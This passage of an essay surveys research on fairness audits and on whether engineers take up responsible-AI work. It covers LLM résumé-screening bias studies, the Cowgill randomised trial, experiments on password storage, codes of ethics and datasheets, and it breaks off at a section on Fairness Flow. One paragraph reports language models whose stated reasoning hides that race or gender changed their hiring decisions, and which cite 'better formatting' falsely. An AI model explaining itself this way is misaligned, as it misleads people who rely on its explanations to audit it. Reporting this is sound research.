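Gao and colleagues did this with 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 real US job postings. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The researchers asked 14 language models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, and allowed only "yes" or "no". A pair shows a preference only if the two answers differ. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, they differed in 1,396 pairs. The model invited only the applicant with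 the white name in 953 of these, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, so the invitation rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for applicants with white names.

A gap that small would be indistinguishable from noise in a 2,000-person test set. None of the 13 newer models favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by up to three points, although two of those results are weak. The other four showed no clear gap. An engineer who relied on the well-known findings about older models would look for bias in the wrong direction.

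With enough pairs, the sampling error nearly vanishes, but the result still depends on what kind of answer the engineer asks for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs with six kinds of answer, including a yes or no, a score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally separated stronger from weaker CVs better than a yes or no did. When a model compared two candidates, its choice depended on which CV came first. The researchers found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

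A badly designed question can create the appearance of discrimination. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to compare CVs that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly picked whichever CV they saw first, and candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to have 0.39 times the success of those with Anglo backgrounds, which would look like severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

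Ties cause a different problem when one candidate is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. When the difference was one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate 83% to 90% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, did so only 44% to 50% of the time, mainly because it often declined to choose. A model that called every pair a tie would pass any test of equal treatment but be useless to a recruiter. The engineer therefore has to test both whether the model is fair and whether it can recognise the better candidate.

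She also has to measure how much the model's answers change for reasons unrelated to the candidates' qualifications. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) reworded and reformatted CVs without changing the facts. Six small open models changed between 28% and 46% of their decisions about which of two candidates was better. If changing a name alters a third of the results, but changing the layout alters just as many, the name itself may have little effect. Larger models may well be more consistent, but she would have to test that.

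When a model writes free text, auditors have no right answer to compare it against. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to summarise CVs, changed the names, and asked again. They scored every summary on five properties, including reading ease and how positive it sounded, and tested whether the scores differed by race or gender. They also had human-resources staff compare summaries, to check that the scores captured differences a recruiter would care about. The summaries hardly differed by gender, but the worst model showed a significant difference by race in about 17% of the tests.

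Reading a model's own explanations is a poor substitute for such tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Castleman and colleagues found models citing "better formatting" to justify choosing between equal candidates whose CVs were formatted much the same.

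The same paper by Karvonen and Marks is the best evidence that the work can be technically hard. In simple tests, telling the models to avoid bias was enough to make them look fair. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but it came back when the researchers told them to be selective. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 test of five models on Japanese CVs, also found that explicit fairness instructions did not remove a preference for women.

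Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal numbers, the long lists that a language model turns text into. They worked out how those numbers differed on average between texts about Black and white people, and between texts about men and women. While the model read a CV, they moved its numbers to the midpoint of each difference. The remaining gap was usually below one point and always below 2.5. One model lost 3.7 points on a general-knowledge test, while others lost almost nothing. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have.

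Hiding names is simpler but less thorough. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao found that models could guess a candidate's ethnic background 76% of the time from activities and interests alone. This did not noticeably affect the scores the models gave, so showing that a model can infer ethnicity is not enough to show that it discriminates.

### Research, routine and drudgery

The steps of the audit differ a great deal in difficulty.

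| Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Finding old applications, removing duplicates, recording groups and outcomes | Drudgery |
| Calculating the four metrics | Simple routine |
| Margins of error, corrections for many comparisons, reweighting | Skilled routine |
| Estimating results for very small subgroups | Skilled routine with existing tools, research where their assumptions fail |
| Writing and checking realistic pairs of CVs | Mostly drudgery, with some skill in the design |
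| Predicting when a language model's bias will appear, and removing it reliably | Open research |

Once someone packages a skilled routine as software, engineers no longer have to do it themselves. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for checking medical models, calculates margins of error for many subgroups and switches to another method when a group has 50 members or fewer. Engineers who use it don't need to work out why the usual formula fails for such small groups, a problem some might have enjoyed.

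The most advanced studies also needed a lot of tedious checking, so an engineer who joined one for the research would still spend days reading CVs. Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs of machine-written CVs by hand and removed four with mistakes. Roy and colleagues had 15 specialists review their job descriptions and CVs.

Responsible-AI work includes hard technical problems, but most of the hours go to other work. An ordinary engineer can run a decent audit of a traditional scoring model with existing methods, and she will spend most of her time on the data. Language models are technically harder to audit because their bias may change with the instructions and job descriptions her company gives them. She cannot just look up whether a model is biased, so she has to design a test for her own system. That is closer to research than what most engineers were doing when Wang and colleagues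 held their interviews in 2023.

### Whether the hardest choices are technical

Many researchers object that an audit begins too late. By the time the engineer compares error rates, someone has already decided to screen applicants with a model, defined "qualified", and chosen which groups to compare. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this problem comes from abstraction, the programmer's habit of leaving out details a task doesn't need. Abstraction makes software manageable, but in fairness work the omitted details may include the people and institutions that determine whether the outcome is fair.

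They describe this as a set of traps, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises. One is failing to model the whole system. The engineer tested the shortlist, but a recruiter decides whom to interview, and the engineer's data leaves out people who never applied. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggests what she might miss. Six models played job seekers and rated their interest in adverts on a ten-point scale. Subtly exclusionary wording lowered the ratings by 0.68 points when the simulated job seeker was white and by 1.60 when they were Black. Simulated job seekers are weak evidence about real ones, but an audit that starts with the applications could not detect such an effect.

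Another trap is carrying a solution from one setting to another. A false positive from COMPAS could keep someone in jail, while a false positive from the hiring model gets someone an interview, so the same formula counts harms in one case and benefits in the other. Selbst and colleagues also warn against expecting mathematics to settle what fairness means, and against assuming that the best solution involves technology. The company in the example might do more for group B by changing where it advertises.

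Choosing a metric is a value judgement for the same reason. Equal true-positive rates protect qualified applicants. With equal precision, recruiters have no reason to trust one group's shortlist less than the other's. Demographic parity may appeal to someone who thinks the base rates are unfair, perhaps because past managers underrated people from group B. Chouldechova, who derived the equation, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

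Some evidence suggests that a technical framing pulls attention away from such questions. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fairness. In the early years, the interviewees' colleagues took little interest in the subject. One interviewee remembered searching online for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair. Datasets and metrics made fairness something computer scientists could measure, compare and publish on, and papers by two of the early researchers have been cited more than 1,000 and more than 4,000 times.

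This is the closest thing so far to a case where recasting fairness as a technical problem raised its priority. But it happened in universities, where a new technical problem also brings grants and publications, so the interviews cannot show whether interest or reward motivated the researchers.

The new attention went mainly to what Fahimi and colleagues call "doable" problems, those that fit the available staff, data, funding and journals. Studies with the people affected were harder to do within those limits. One researcher wanted to know what users thought of a system but asked his own colleagues instead. Another sent doctoral students without formal training to observe partner organisations for a few days. A third thought computer scientists should leave "political" questions alone. Most of the ten researchers came from a single EU-funded project, so other laboratories may differ. A similar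 tendency to favour tractable problems could affect AI safety research.

Practitioners do notice the messier questions. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) interviewed 22 people who build machine-learning systems. These practitioners adapted their work to imperfect conditions but did not systematically record how. If the engineer counted people as qualified when a manager had promoted them within two years, but didn't record that choice, her audit would look purely technical to later readers.

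Supporters of formal work reply that it exposes such choices. For COMPAS, the mathematics showed that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors mattered, and that no better program could satisfy both while the base rates differed. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no definition of fairness. They conclude that, outside a few special cases, people can reasonably criticise any risk score as biased, whether a machine or a person produced it. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, 2019) also uses risk assessment in criminal justice to argue that rigorous analysis helps people from different disciplines find where they actually disagree.

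The reply is convincing for choices that appear in the calculation. The engineer can show the hiring director that equal error rates could mean interviewing one unqualified person from group B for every qualified one, and ask whether that is acceptable. She can't show how the choices affect people who never saw the advert, because they are not in her data. Even a clear account of the options helps only if she takes it to the director, and an engineer who took the work for its mathematics may not see that as her job.

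## A randomised trial with about 400 machine-learning engineers

The engineer in the hiring audit could correct a skewed sample in an afternoon, but only if she noticed the problem and thought it worth the time. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested what leads engineers to make such corrections. They gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same assignment under randomly chosen conditions and compared the resulting models. Most of the evidence about grunt work, by contrast, comes from what people told interviewers.

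### One assignment, four versions

Each engineer had to build a model that predicts how well people do at maths from the kind of facts they put on a job application. The data came from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills in many countries. The engineers trained their models on a sample of the people surveyed and predicted the scores of 20,000 others. Employers can rarely check predictions about the people they reject, but everyone in the survey had taken the same test, so the researchers could compare each of the 8.2 million predictions with a true score.

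Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at about master's level at a large university. More than half of them had already graduated, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a well-known company, but their median work experience was eight months. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had a median of just over three years' experience, through an online platform.

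There were four versions of the assignment:

- **Biased data:** the training sample had realistic gaps in whom it included.
- **Better data:** the training sample had no such gaps.
- **Biased data and a reminder:** a short, non-technical note warned that algorithms can be biased.
- **Biased data, a reminder and technical guidance:** engineers also received a plain, jargon-free paper on correcting a skewed sample.

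The bias worked against women. The study's registered plan, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) filed under a slightly different title, describes a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If a sample leaves out many of the women who are good at maths, a model trained on it will predict low scores for women. The technical paper drew on research into two remedies, reweighting (as in the hiring audit) and creating artificial examples of people the sample underrepresents.

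Within each version, the researchers also randomised the rewards. The students did the task as graded homework, and their marks depended on the accuracy of their predictions. The plan set two pass marks and two rates of extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The researchers scored everyone on a representative group of people, even the engineers who had trained their models on biased data. Engineers who corrected the bias could therefore expect a better score, so they didn't have to choose between fairness and doing well.

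To test whether gender affected the models' predictions, the researchers included pairs of candidates who were identical except that one was a man and the other a woman. If a model predicted a lower score for the woman, her gender had lowered the prediction. A model could pass this test and still underrate women, for example by predicting low scores for people in jobs that mostly women do. Comparing the predictions with the true scores would reveal that.

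### Better data made engineers work harder

Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to rewards, and the rest came from the data itself. The four-page published summary gives a number only for this behavioural effect and describes the others in words. Cowgill and colleagues refer readers to a 44-page working paper for the full results.

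Engineers with better data spent more hours on their models and responded more to the differences in rewards. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that data, effort and incentives are complementary, meaning each does more good when the others are better. Suppose an engineer will work another hour only if it cuts her model's errors by at least 1%. With good data, her tenth hour might cut them by 2%, so she carries on. With biased data, the same hour might cut them by only half a percent, because she is fine-tuning a model of the wrong people, so she stops. A bonus will also tempt her less if the extra hours hardly bring her closer to earning it. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), an account of a seminar that Cowgill gave, gives this as the reason both the data and the programmers contributed to the bias.

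An engineer who stops early may have judged, correctly, that more work would achieve little, though a manager might think she is bored. Giving her better data would make more work worthwhile, but telling her that the problem is technically fascinating would not. However, Sambasivan and colleagues found that employers seldom reward people for collecting data.

Good data makes an engineer's hours more useful, but a good AI agent may reduce effort by making those hours seem unnecessary. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI they work with improves, because it can increasingly do the job without them.

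### The reminder made models more accurate but hardly less biased

The simple reminder improved accuracy, mainly by reducing variance. In statistics, bias is how far predictions are too high or too low on average, and variance is how widely they scatter around their average.

Suppose a woman's true score is 270 and five engineers' models predict 240, 250, 260, 270 and 280. The average prediction is 260, which underrates her by ten points. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, or 10² + 200 = 300. If the predictions were 250, 255, 260, 265 and 270, the average squared error would be 10² + 50 = 150. These models would be much more accurate, but their average prediction would still underrate her by ten points.

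Perhaps the reminder made engineers more careful in general, and they checked their models more thoroughly without working out what was wrong with the sample. According to *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), to correct a bias people have to be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and know how to adjust their decisions. At one company, psychological tests and lectures increased employees' awareness and motivation but did not make their decisions less biased. A general warning about algorithms has the same weakness, because it does not tell an engineer whom her model underrates or what to do about it.

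Stereotypes may also have made the fault harder to notice, because someone who expects men to be better at maths would see nothing odd in a model that predicts it. Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment in a coding test for applicants to research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Applicants who made a certain simple mistake were randomly assigned to see either an expected or an unexpected result, and those who saw the unexpected result were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake.

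### Most engineers did not follow the technical guidance

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and they ended up with worse models than engineers who had only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated in their plan that programmers might not understand the techniques, or might ignore or misapply them.

The paper may have done harm, perhaps by taking up time or encouraging half-finished corrections. But the comparison is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the researchers randomised who received the paper and could not randomise who understood it. Suppose a third of all engineers are strong and build models worth 90 points, while the rest build models worth 60. Engineers given only a reminder will average 70. If only the strong engineers follow the technical paper, those who ignore it will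 average 60, even if it had no effect on them. Likewise, the engineers who understood it might have built fairer models without it.

Ready-made software might have helped more of them. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) mentions several free toolkits that help developers build fairer models. One, IBM's AIF360, offers fairness metrics and methods for reducing bias. An engineer today could also give the technical paper to an AI agent, so fewer engineers should get stuck on the programming, though they still have to ask for the correction and check that it worked.

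Women, members of minorities and engineers with low scores on a psychological test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased code than others. VentureBeat had to correct its headline and article after misreading the findings. The pattern of mistakes did differ by gender. Two men's models were more likely to be wrong about the same people, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. Averaging two equally good models halves the variance of their errors if the errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only a quarter if they have a correlation of 0.5.

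### Technical content without a technical appeal

None of the four versions presented fairness as an interesting challenge. The technical paper gave engineers a method they might have found dull, so its poor results do not show that a more attractive description would fail. The results do count against the belief that engineers will take up fairness work once they see its technical side. These engineers had a technical problem, a published solution and a reward for using it, and most still did not follow the advice.

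The reminder is closer to a change of framing, because it added a few words without changing the data or the rewards. Those words were enough to change the models that engineers built, which is better evidence that wording matters than anything in the interviews by Wang and colleagues. But the reminder was a warning, and most of the improvement was in accuracy.

The researchers also measured a different outcome from the one in the argument about grunt work. They measured how good the models were, whereas priority is about which task an engineer does when she cannot do them all. Everyone in the trial had the same assignment, so nobody had to choose between fairness and a missing feature. The closest measure of priority is the number of hours engineers worked. Those hours rose when the data was better, which is a change to the task rather than to its description.

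### Homework and ordinary jobs

Graded homework resembles a job in some ways, since students also have deadlines and other things to do. Cowgill and colleagues note that the bootcamp's students often go on to large internet companies. The biggest difference is probably how the models are scored. At a company, the test data often has the same gaps as the training data, as it would with the poaching records, so correcting the bias could make the model's score worse. In the trial, correcting the bias improved the score, so engineers had a stronger reason to do it than many have at work. But an employee may have weeks to spend on the problem and a fairness specialist to ask.

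The freelancers were closer to ordinary engineers, but there were only 60 of them, compared with the 200 in the registered plan. That left about 15 for each of the four versions, far too few to tell whether experienced engineers respond differently from students. Another problem with using students was that classmates talk to each other and may copy, so the researchers adapted the design to limit this.

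Cowgill's CV (May 2026) lists the experiment only as a 2020 conference paper. Later research has mostly tested related questions, as Ferman and Finamor did with coding errors. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), 11 practitioners thought aloud as they tried two unfamiliar toolkits on a realistic task about allocating educational resources. Such sessions can show where people get stuck, but not whether a different description would have kept them going. Research on programmers' intentions can't show this either. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) examines how AI programmers' social attitudes relate to their intention to correct bias, but programmers who intend to fix a model may not have time to do it.

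### How to test the description itself

A direct test would have to change only how the work is described. Suppose a large company invites its engineers to check their models for bias every three months. The check takes two days, and each engineer can accept or spend that time on another useful task, such as tidying up old code. The company randomly varies how the invitation describes the check.

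| Version | What the invitation contains |
|---|---|
| Routine | A plain request to run the quarterly fairness check |
| Technical challenge | The same request, plus a paragraph on why error rates for very small groups are hard to estimate |
| Harm | The same request, plus a paragraph on who could lose out if the model is wrong |
| Reward | The plain request, plus credit towards promotion |

Comparing the routine and technical versions would show whether the description matters. The paragraph about harm, which should be as long as the technical one, would show whether engineers respond to difficulty in particular or to any sign that someone has thought about the task. The version with a reward would let the company compare the effect of the wording with the effect of a reward.

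The technical paragraph has to be true, so the company could use it only for models with small groups, where the statistics are difficult. It also has to leave out advice on method. Otherwise the engineers who read it might do better because they know more, and the company would have repeated part of the Columbia experiment.

Engineers should not know which wording is being tested. Similarly, in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, researchers varied the format of task requirements for developers at a firm without telling them the hypotheses. Sending the same version to a whole team would make colleagues less likely to compare invitations.

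The company would record who accepts, how long they work and whether they find a fault the researchers have planted in the data. It should also record whether anyone fixes the model or delays a launch because of the check. An appealing description might well attract more volunteers without changing any of that.

*Willingness to Be Paid* (2021) instead measured the effect by the lowest pay college students would accept for computer programming. That amount depended most on whether they enjoyed programming and on what else they could do with the time. Giving randomly chosen students extra information about the task made no difference. An encouraging message sometimes lowered students' confidence and raised the pay they required.

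The students' enjoyment mattered, but a few words did not easily change how they saw the work. Telling engineers that fairness is hard might similarly put off those who already doubt their ability. The company could ask each engineer how large a bonus she would need to choose the fairness check over the other task. If the typical answer fell from $200 to $150 with the technical wording, that wording would be worth about $50 per engineer.

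The trial would need nearly 1,200 engineers, about 290 per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 20% accept the routine invitation and 30% accept the technical one. It would need more if whole teams received the same version. With 100 engineers per version, roughly the size of the groups in the Columbia experiment, the trial would reliably detect only an increase from 20% to about 38%. A company as large as Microsoft could find enough engineers.

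The trial should also run for at least a year. If an engineer accepts because the problem sounds hard, but then spends most of her two days removing duplicate records, she may choose the old code next time.

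## Smaller experiments on what developers and managers are told

A trial with 1,200 engineers would be expensive, and few companies could run it. Researchers have run smaller experiments on how developers and managers respond to different messages, though none presented fairness as an interesting problem. One varied people's pay as well as their instructions, and another added equations to an argument about bias.

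| What people read | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to store passwords securely | 40 students, then 43 freelancers | Whether their code did so |
| A professional code of ethics | 63 students and 105 professional developers | Choices in 11 imaginary situations |
| A description of the training data | 23 machine-learning engineers | Whether they raised an ethical problem |
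| An expert's report, with or without equations | About 500 people with management experience | Whether they would adopt an algorithm |

### Asking for secure passwords

A website should never store passwords as users typed them, because a thief who copied the database could log in as anyone. The standard method is to store a hash, a string that is easy to compute from the password but hard to turn back into it. A good program also adds random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Free libraries let a developer do all this in a few lines of code.

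Many developers still store passwords insecurely. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) suggests that they may not think about security or may find it too complex. Another possible explanation, based on the argument about grunt work, is that they find it dull.

*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments with students and then with freelancers. Forty computer science students wrote the registration process for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and did not mention security to the others. Twelve of the 20 students told to store passwords securely provided at least some security. None of the other 20 did, although two tried and gave up. Of the 28 students whose code was insecure, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer.

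To test that excuse, the researchers posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They randomly varied whether the job offer asked for secure password storage and whether it promised €100 or €200. One freelancer guessed that it was a study, which left 42. The table shows how many stored passwords securely in the first version they submitted.

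| | €100 | €200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 | 13 of 21 |
| Offer did not mention security | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 21 |
| Total | 6 of 20 | 11 of 22 | 17 of 42 |

The instruction raised the share of secure submissions from 19% to 62%. The share was 30% at the lower pay and 50% at double that pay, a difference that could easily be chance. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could detect only very large effects, so it does not show that pay is unimportant. It also did not test a bonus for security, because freelancers earned the same whether or not they secured the passwords.

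Pay did affect who took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 14 of 20 freelancers accepted it at €200, but only 11 of 31 accepted it at €100. When it did not mention security, 12 of 18 accepted it at €100. Freelancers apparently saw security as extra work that deserved extra pay, and one later asked for another €20 to add it. The comparison is also less reliable because people willing to do the more demanding job for €100 may differ in skill from those who took the easier one.

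When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, the supposed client asked for secure storage. Twelve of the 18 freelancers who were asked then added it, and the typical freelancer needed about three hours. One called the job "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes. Several said that clients who want security should put it in the task description. Most of the freelancers could evidently do at least a basic version of the work and didn't mind doing it, but had not considered it part of the job.

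The instruction had less effect on the quality of the work. The researchers counted any hash as secure, and five of the 13 successful freelancers who received the instruction scored only one point out of seven for quality because they had used an outdated method without a salt. Eight freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites text in other characters, so anyone can reverse it. Some of the students had worked with a framework that had secure storage built in, and nearly all who used this feature scored six.

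Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code. Interviews about responsible AI may well have the same problem, since an engineer who sincerely says she always considers fairness might not run a bias test unless told to.

Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research. Of the 22 who received the instruction, 15 stored passwords securely, compared with 5 of the 21 who did not receive it. These results are so close to the earlier ones that the artificial setting probably made little difference.

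### Giving developers a code of ethics

A code of ethics is much less specific. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes one intended as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions.

Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that its culture was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations, many adapted from real dilemmas that developers had posted online. For each situation, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer who wanted to keep working could copy the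 company's data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either the students or the professionals. The researchers tracked how students used the page with the code, and the result was the same when they left out the two who had barely looked at it.

The experiment is weaker evidence against moral appeals in general. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a long moral message with a short one. Some situations left little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to stay late. The experiment could also have missed modest effects. In a situation about collecting users' data, 56% of participants with the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 42% of those without it. That gap may be real,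 but with 11 situations, a gap like this could easily appear in one of them by chance.

News stories may work better than principles. One situation that McNamara and colleagues gave students resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, but students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their own decisions with well-known scandals. However, they did not control who knew the story, and students who follow the news might have refused anyway. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues is better evidence for stories because they assigned the stories at random.

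The password instruction specified one feature, and the client could check the database for it. Someone who has read a code of ethics still has to work out how it applies to her task, and nobody checks whether she does.

### Describing the training data

Another approach is to give engineers a datasheet, a document that records how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

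Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a project for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted its cameras to recognise repeat thieves and detect suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a sample of 171 photographs for training the system, which Boyd had chosen so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud.

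Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Boyd's datasheet also pointed out that the photographs came mostly from white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to their use, so some engineers may have just repeated what they had read.

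The engineers' comments are more informative than the count. One engineer, while reading about how the photographs had been sampled, remarked that image processing often has trouble with skin tones. Another dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant, then reached a question about the effects on the people photographed and reported "starting to think other thoughts here beyond the immediate task at hand". Half of the concerns prompted by the datasheet came up during technical passages. This somewhat supports a technical approach, since engineers who read about sampling for practical reasons may end up thinking about who could be harmed.

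After the task, Boyd asked about the engineers' plans and their limitations, and finally whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems. By the end of these questions, 22 of the 23 had named at least one. The exception had received a datasheet but never opened it. Most of the engineers could see a problem when asked, even if they had not brought it up while working. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the engineers may have been thinking about race and policing more than usual.

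Engineers who noticed the problem did not always think of a sensible remedy. When asked how to deal with the lack of dark-skinned faces, two considered darkening the photographs of white people. One dropped the idea after remembering that facial features differ too, but the other looked for a way to automate it. Only one engineer considered stopping the project.

A datasheet may make fairness problems easier to notice, but only if someone has already done the grunt work of filling it in. Boyd did this herself. In a company, an employee would have to do it, and engineers tend to dislike this kind of paperwork. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports, from interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, that their documentation was mostly improvised and short-sighted.

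### Adding equations to an argument

Of these studies, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) comes closest to testing technical presentation. It reports two online experiments from January 2020, each with about 500 Americans who had management experience. Participants read two business cases and decided in each whether a company should adopt an algorithm. One algorithm would screen job applicants, and 71% of the people it recommended for technical jobs were men. The other would set interest rates on loans, and it charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly more than white ones.

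Some participants in the first experiment also read an opinion article with the second case. One article presented bias in AI as unavoidable, and another argued that algorithms can be less biased than people. The pessimistic article lowered managers' recommendations by 0.28 standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary. If ratings typically fell within 20 points of the average on a 100-point scale, that would be a drop of nearly six points. The optimistic article raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations, though this result is less certain.

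Managers who read the pessimistic article also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. Many responded by keeping the existing human process, which was more unequal than the algorithm in the research behind both cases. Frightening managers about bias can therefore lead them to abandon a system that engineers could have improved. That would not give fairness work higher priority, and it might leave applicants worse off.

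The second experiment tested the effect of what the researchers call "scientific veneer". Participants read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. The expert was a sociologist in the plain version and a physicist in the scientific version, which was also laid out like a scientific paper and used mathematical symbols to repeat points made in the text. For example, "p < 0.00001" appeared next to a sentence about how the findings were unlikely to be luck.

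In Cowgill and colleagues' tables, the scientific style had a clear effect only on critical reports, and only when managers had to give a yes or no. In that case it lowered adoption by 0.21 standard deviations. The paper concludes that the style made both favourable and critical reports more persuasive, but the figure of 0.27 it gives for favourable reports is the difference between the style's effects on the two kinds of report. The effect on favourable reports is 0.06 (−0.21 + 0.27), which is too small to distinguish from zero.

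When managers rated the algorithm on a scale instead, the scientific style made no clear difference. The expert's recommendation mattered far more. A favourable report raised ratings by 1.1 standard deviations compared with a critical one.

Even the yes-or-no result is doubtful. In those answers, the estimated difference between the hiring and lending cases is exactly zero, and the effects of the arguments reverse almost perfectly when managers imagine that engineers have spent six months fixing the algorithm. Real opinions are unlikely to produce such neat results, so the data may contain an error. The researchers also report that equations changed managers' beliefs about whether engineers could fix the bias, but this finding relies on the same answers.

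If the effect is real, the equations, the layout or the physics degree could have caused it. The effect would also be on how much managers trust an expert, whereas the argument about grunt work is about engineers who want to solve a problem themselves. A manager might find a report more convincing because it contains mathematics, even if she doesn't want to read the mathematics.

Relevant facts influenced managers more than the scientific style did. The researchers showed a random third of participants how unequal the existing process was, which raised recommendations by 0.65 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.55 in the second. An engineer who wants a manager's support for a bias test may therefore do better by showing what currently happens to applicants than by explaining why the statistics are difficult.

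### Instructions to developers who use AI assistants

Of the four approaches, the explicit instruction has the best evidence, but fairness is harder to ask for than secure password storage. Programmers largely agree on how to store a password, whereas in the hiring audit "make the shortlist fair" had at least four meanings, and a manager could not tell from a finished model which one the engineer had chosen. A useful instruction would have to name the groups, the metric and the largest acceptable gap, so somebody has to decide these before the engineer starts.

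Developers who use AI coding assistants face the same difficulty when they write instructions for the assistants. Recent studies of these assistants have mostly been about security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot was more likely to produce secure code when developers gave it clear, specific security instructions, though the code was still far from fully secure.

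A general request for security or fairness may not be enough. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) describes five attempts to have ChatGPT write a program that stores a password securely. Four of the five programs used a suitable library, but the average score was only three out of eight on criteria from the password studies. Today's models should do considerably better. A general request to be fair likewise had little effect on the agents that built skin-cancer models.

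Better assistants could solve the password problem by using a secure method whether or not the developer asks. They could not do the same for fairness without knowing which metric to use. But before writing any code, an assistant could ask the developer which groups the model might treat differently. Nearly all of Boyd's engineers named a problem once they were asked directly. She suggests asking at irregular intervals, because developers who see the same question on every form may start answering "no" out of habit.

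## Facebook's Fairness Flow and Microsoft's security reviews

A company that wants engineers to do more responsible-AI work can build a good tool and let them decide whether to use it, as Facebook (now Meta) did with Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias launched in 2018. It can also make the work part of everyone's job, as Microsoft did in August 2024, though for security rather than fairness. If engineers only needed to see that fairness was a serious technical problem, Facebook's tool should have spread without anyone requiring it.

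### How Fairness Flow measures bias

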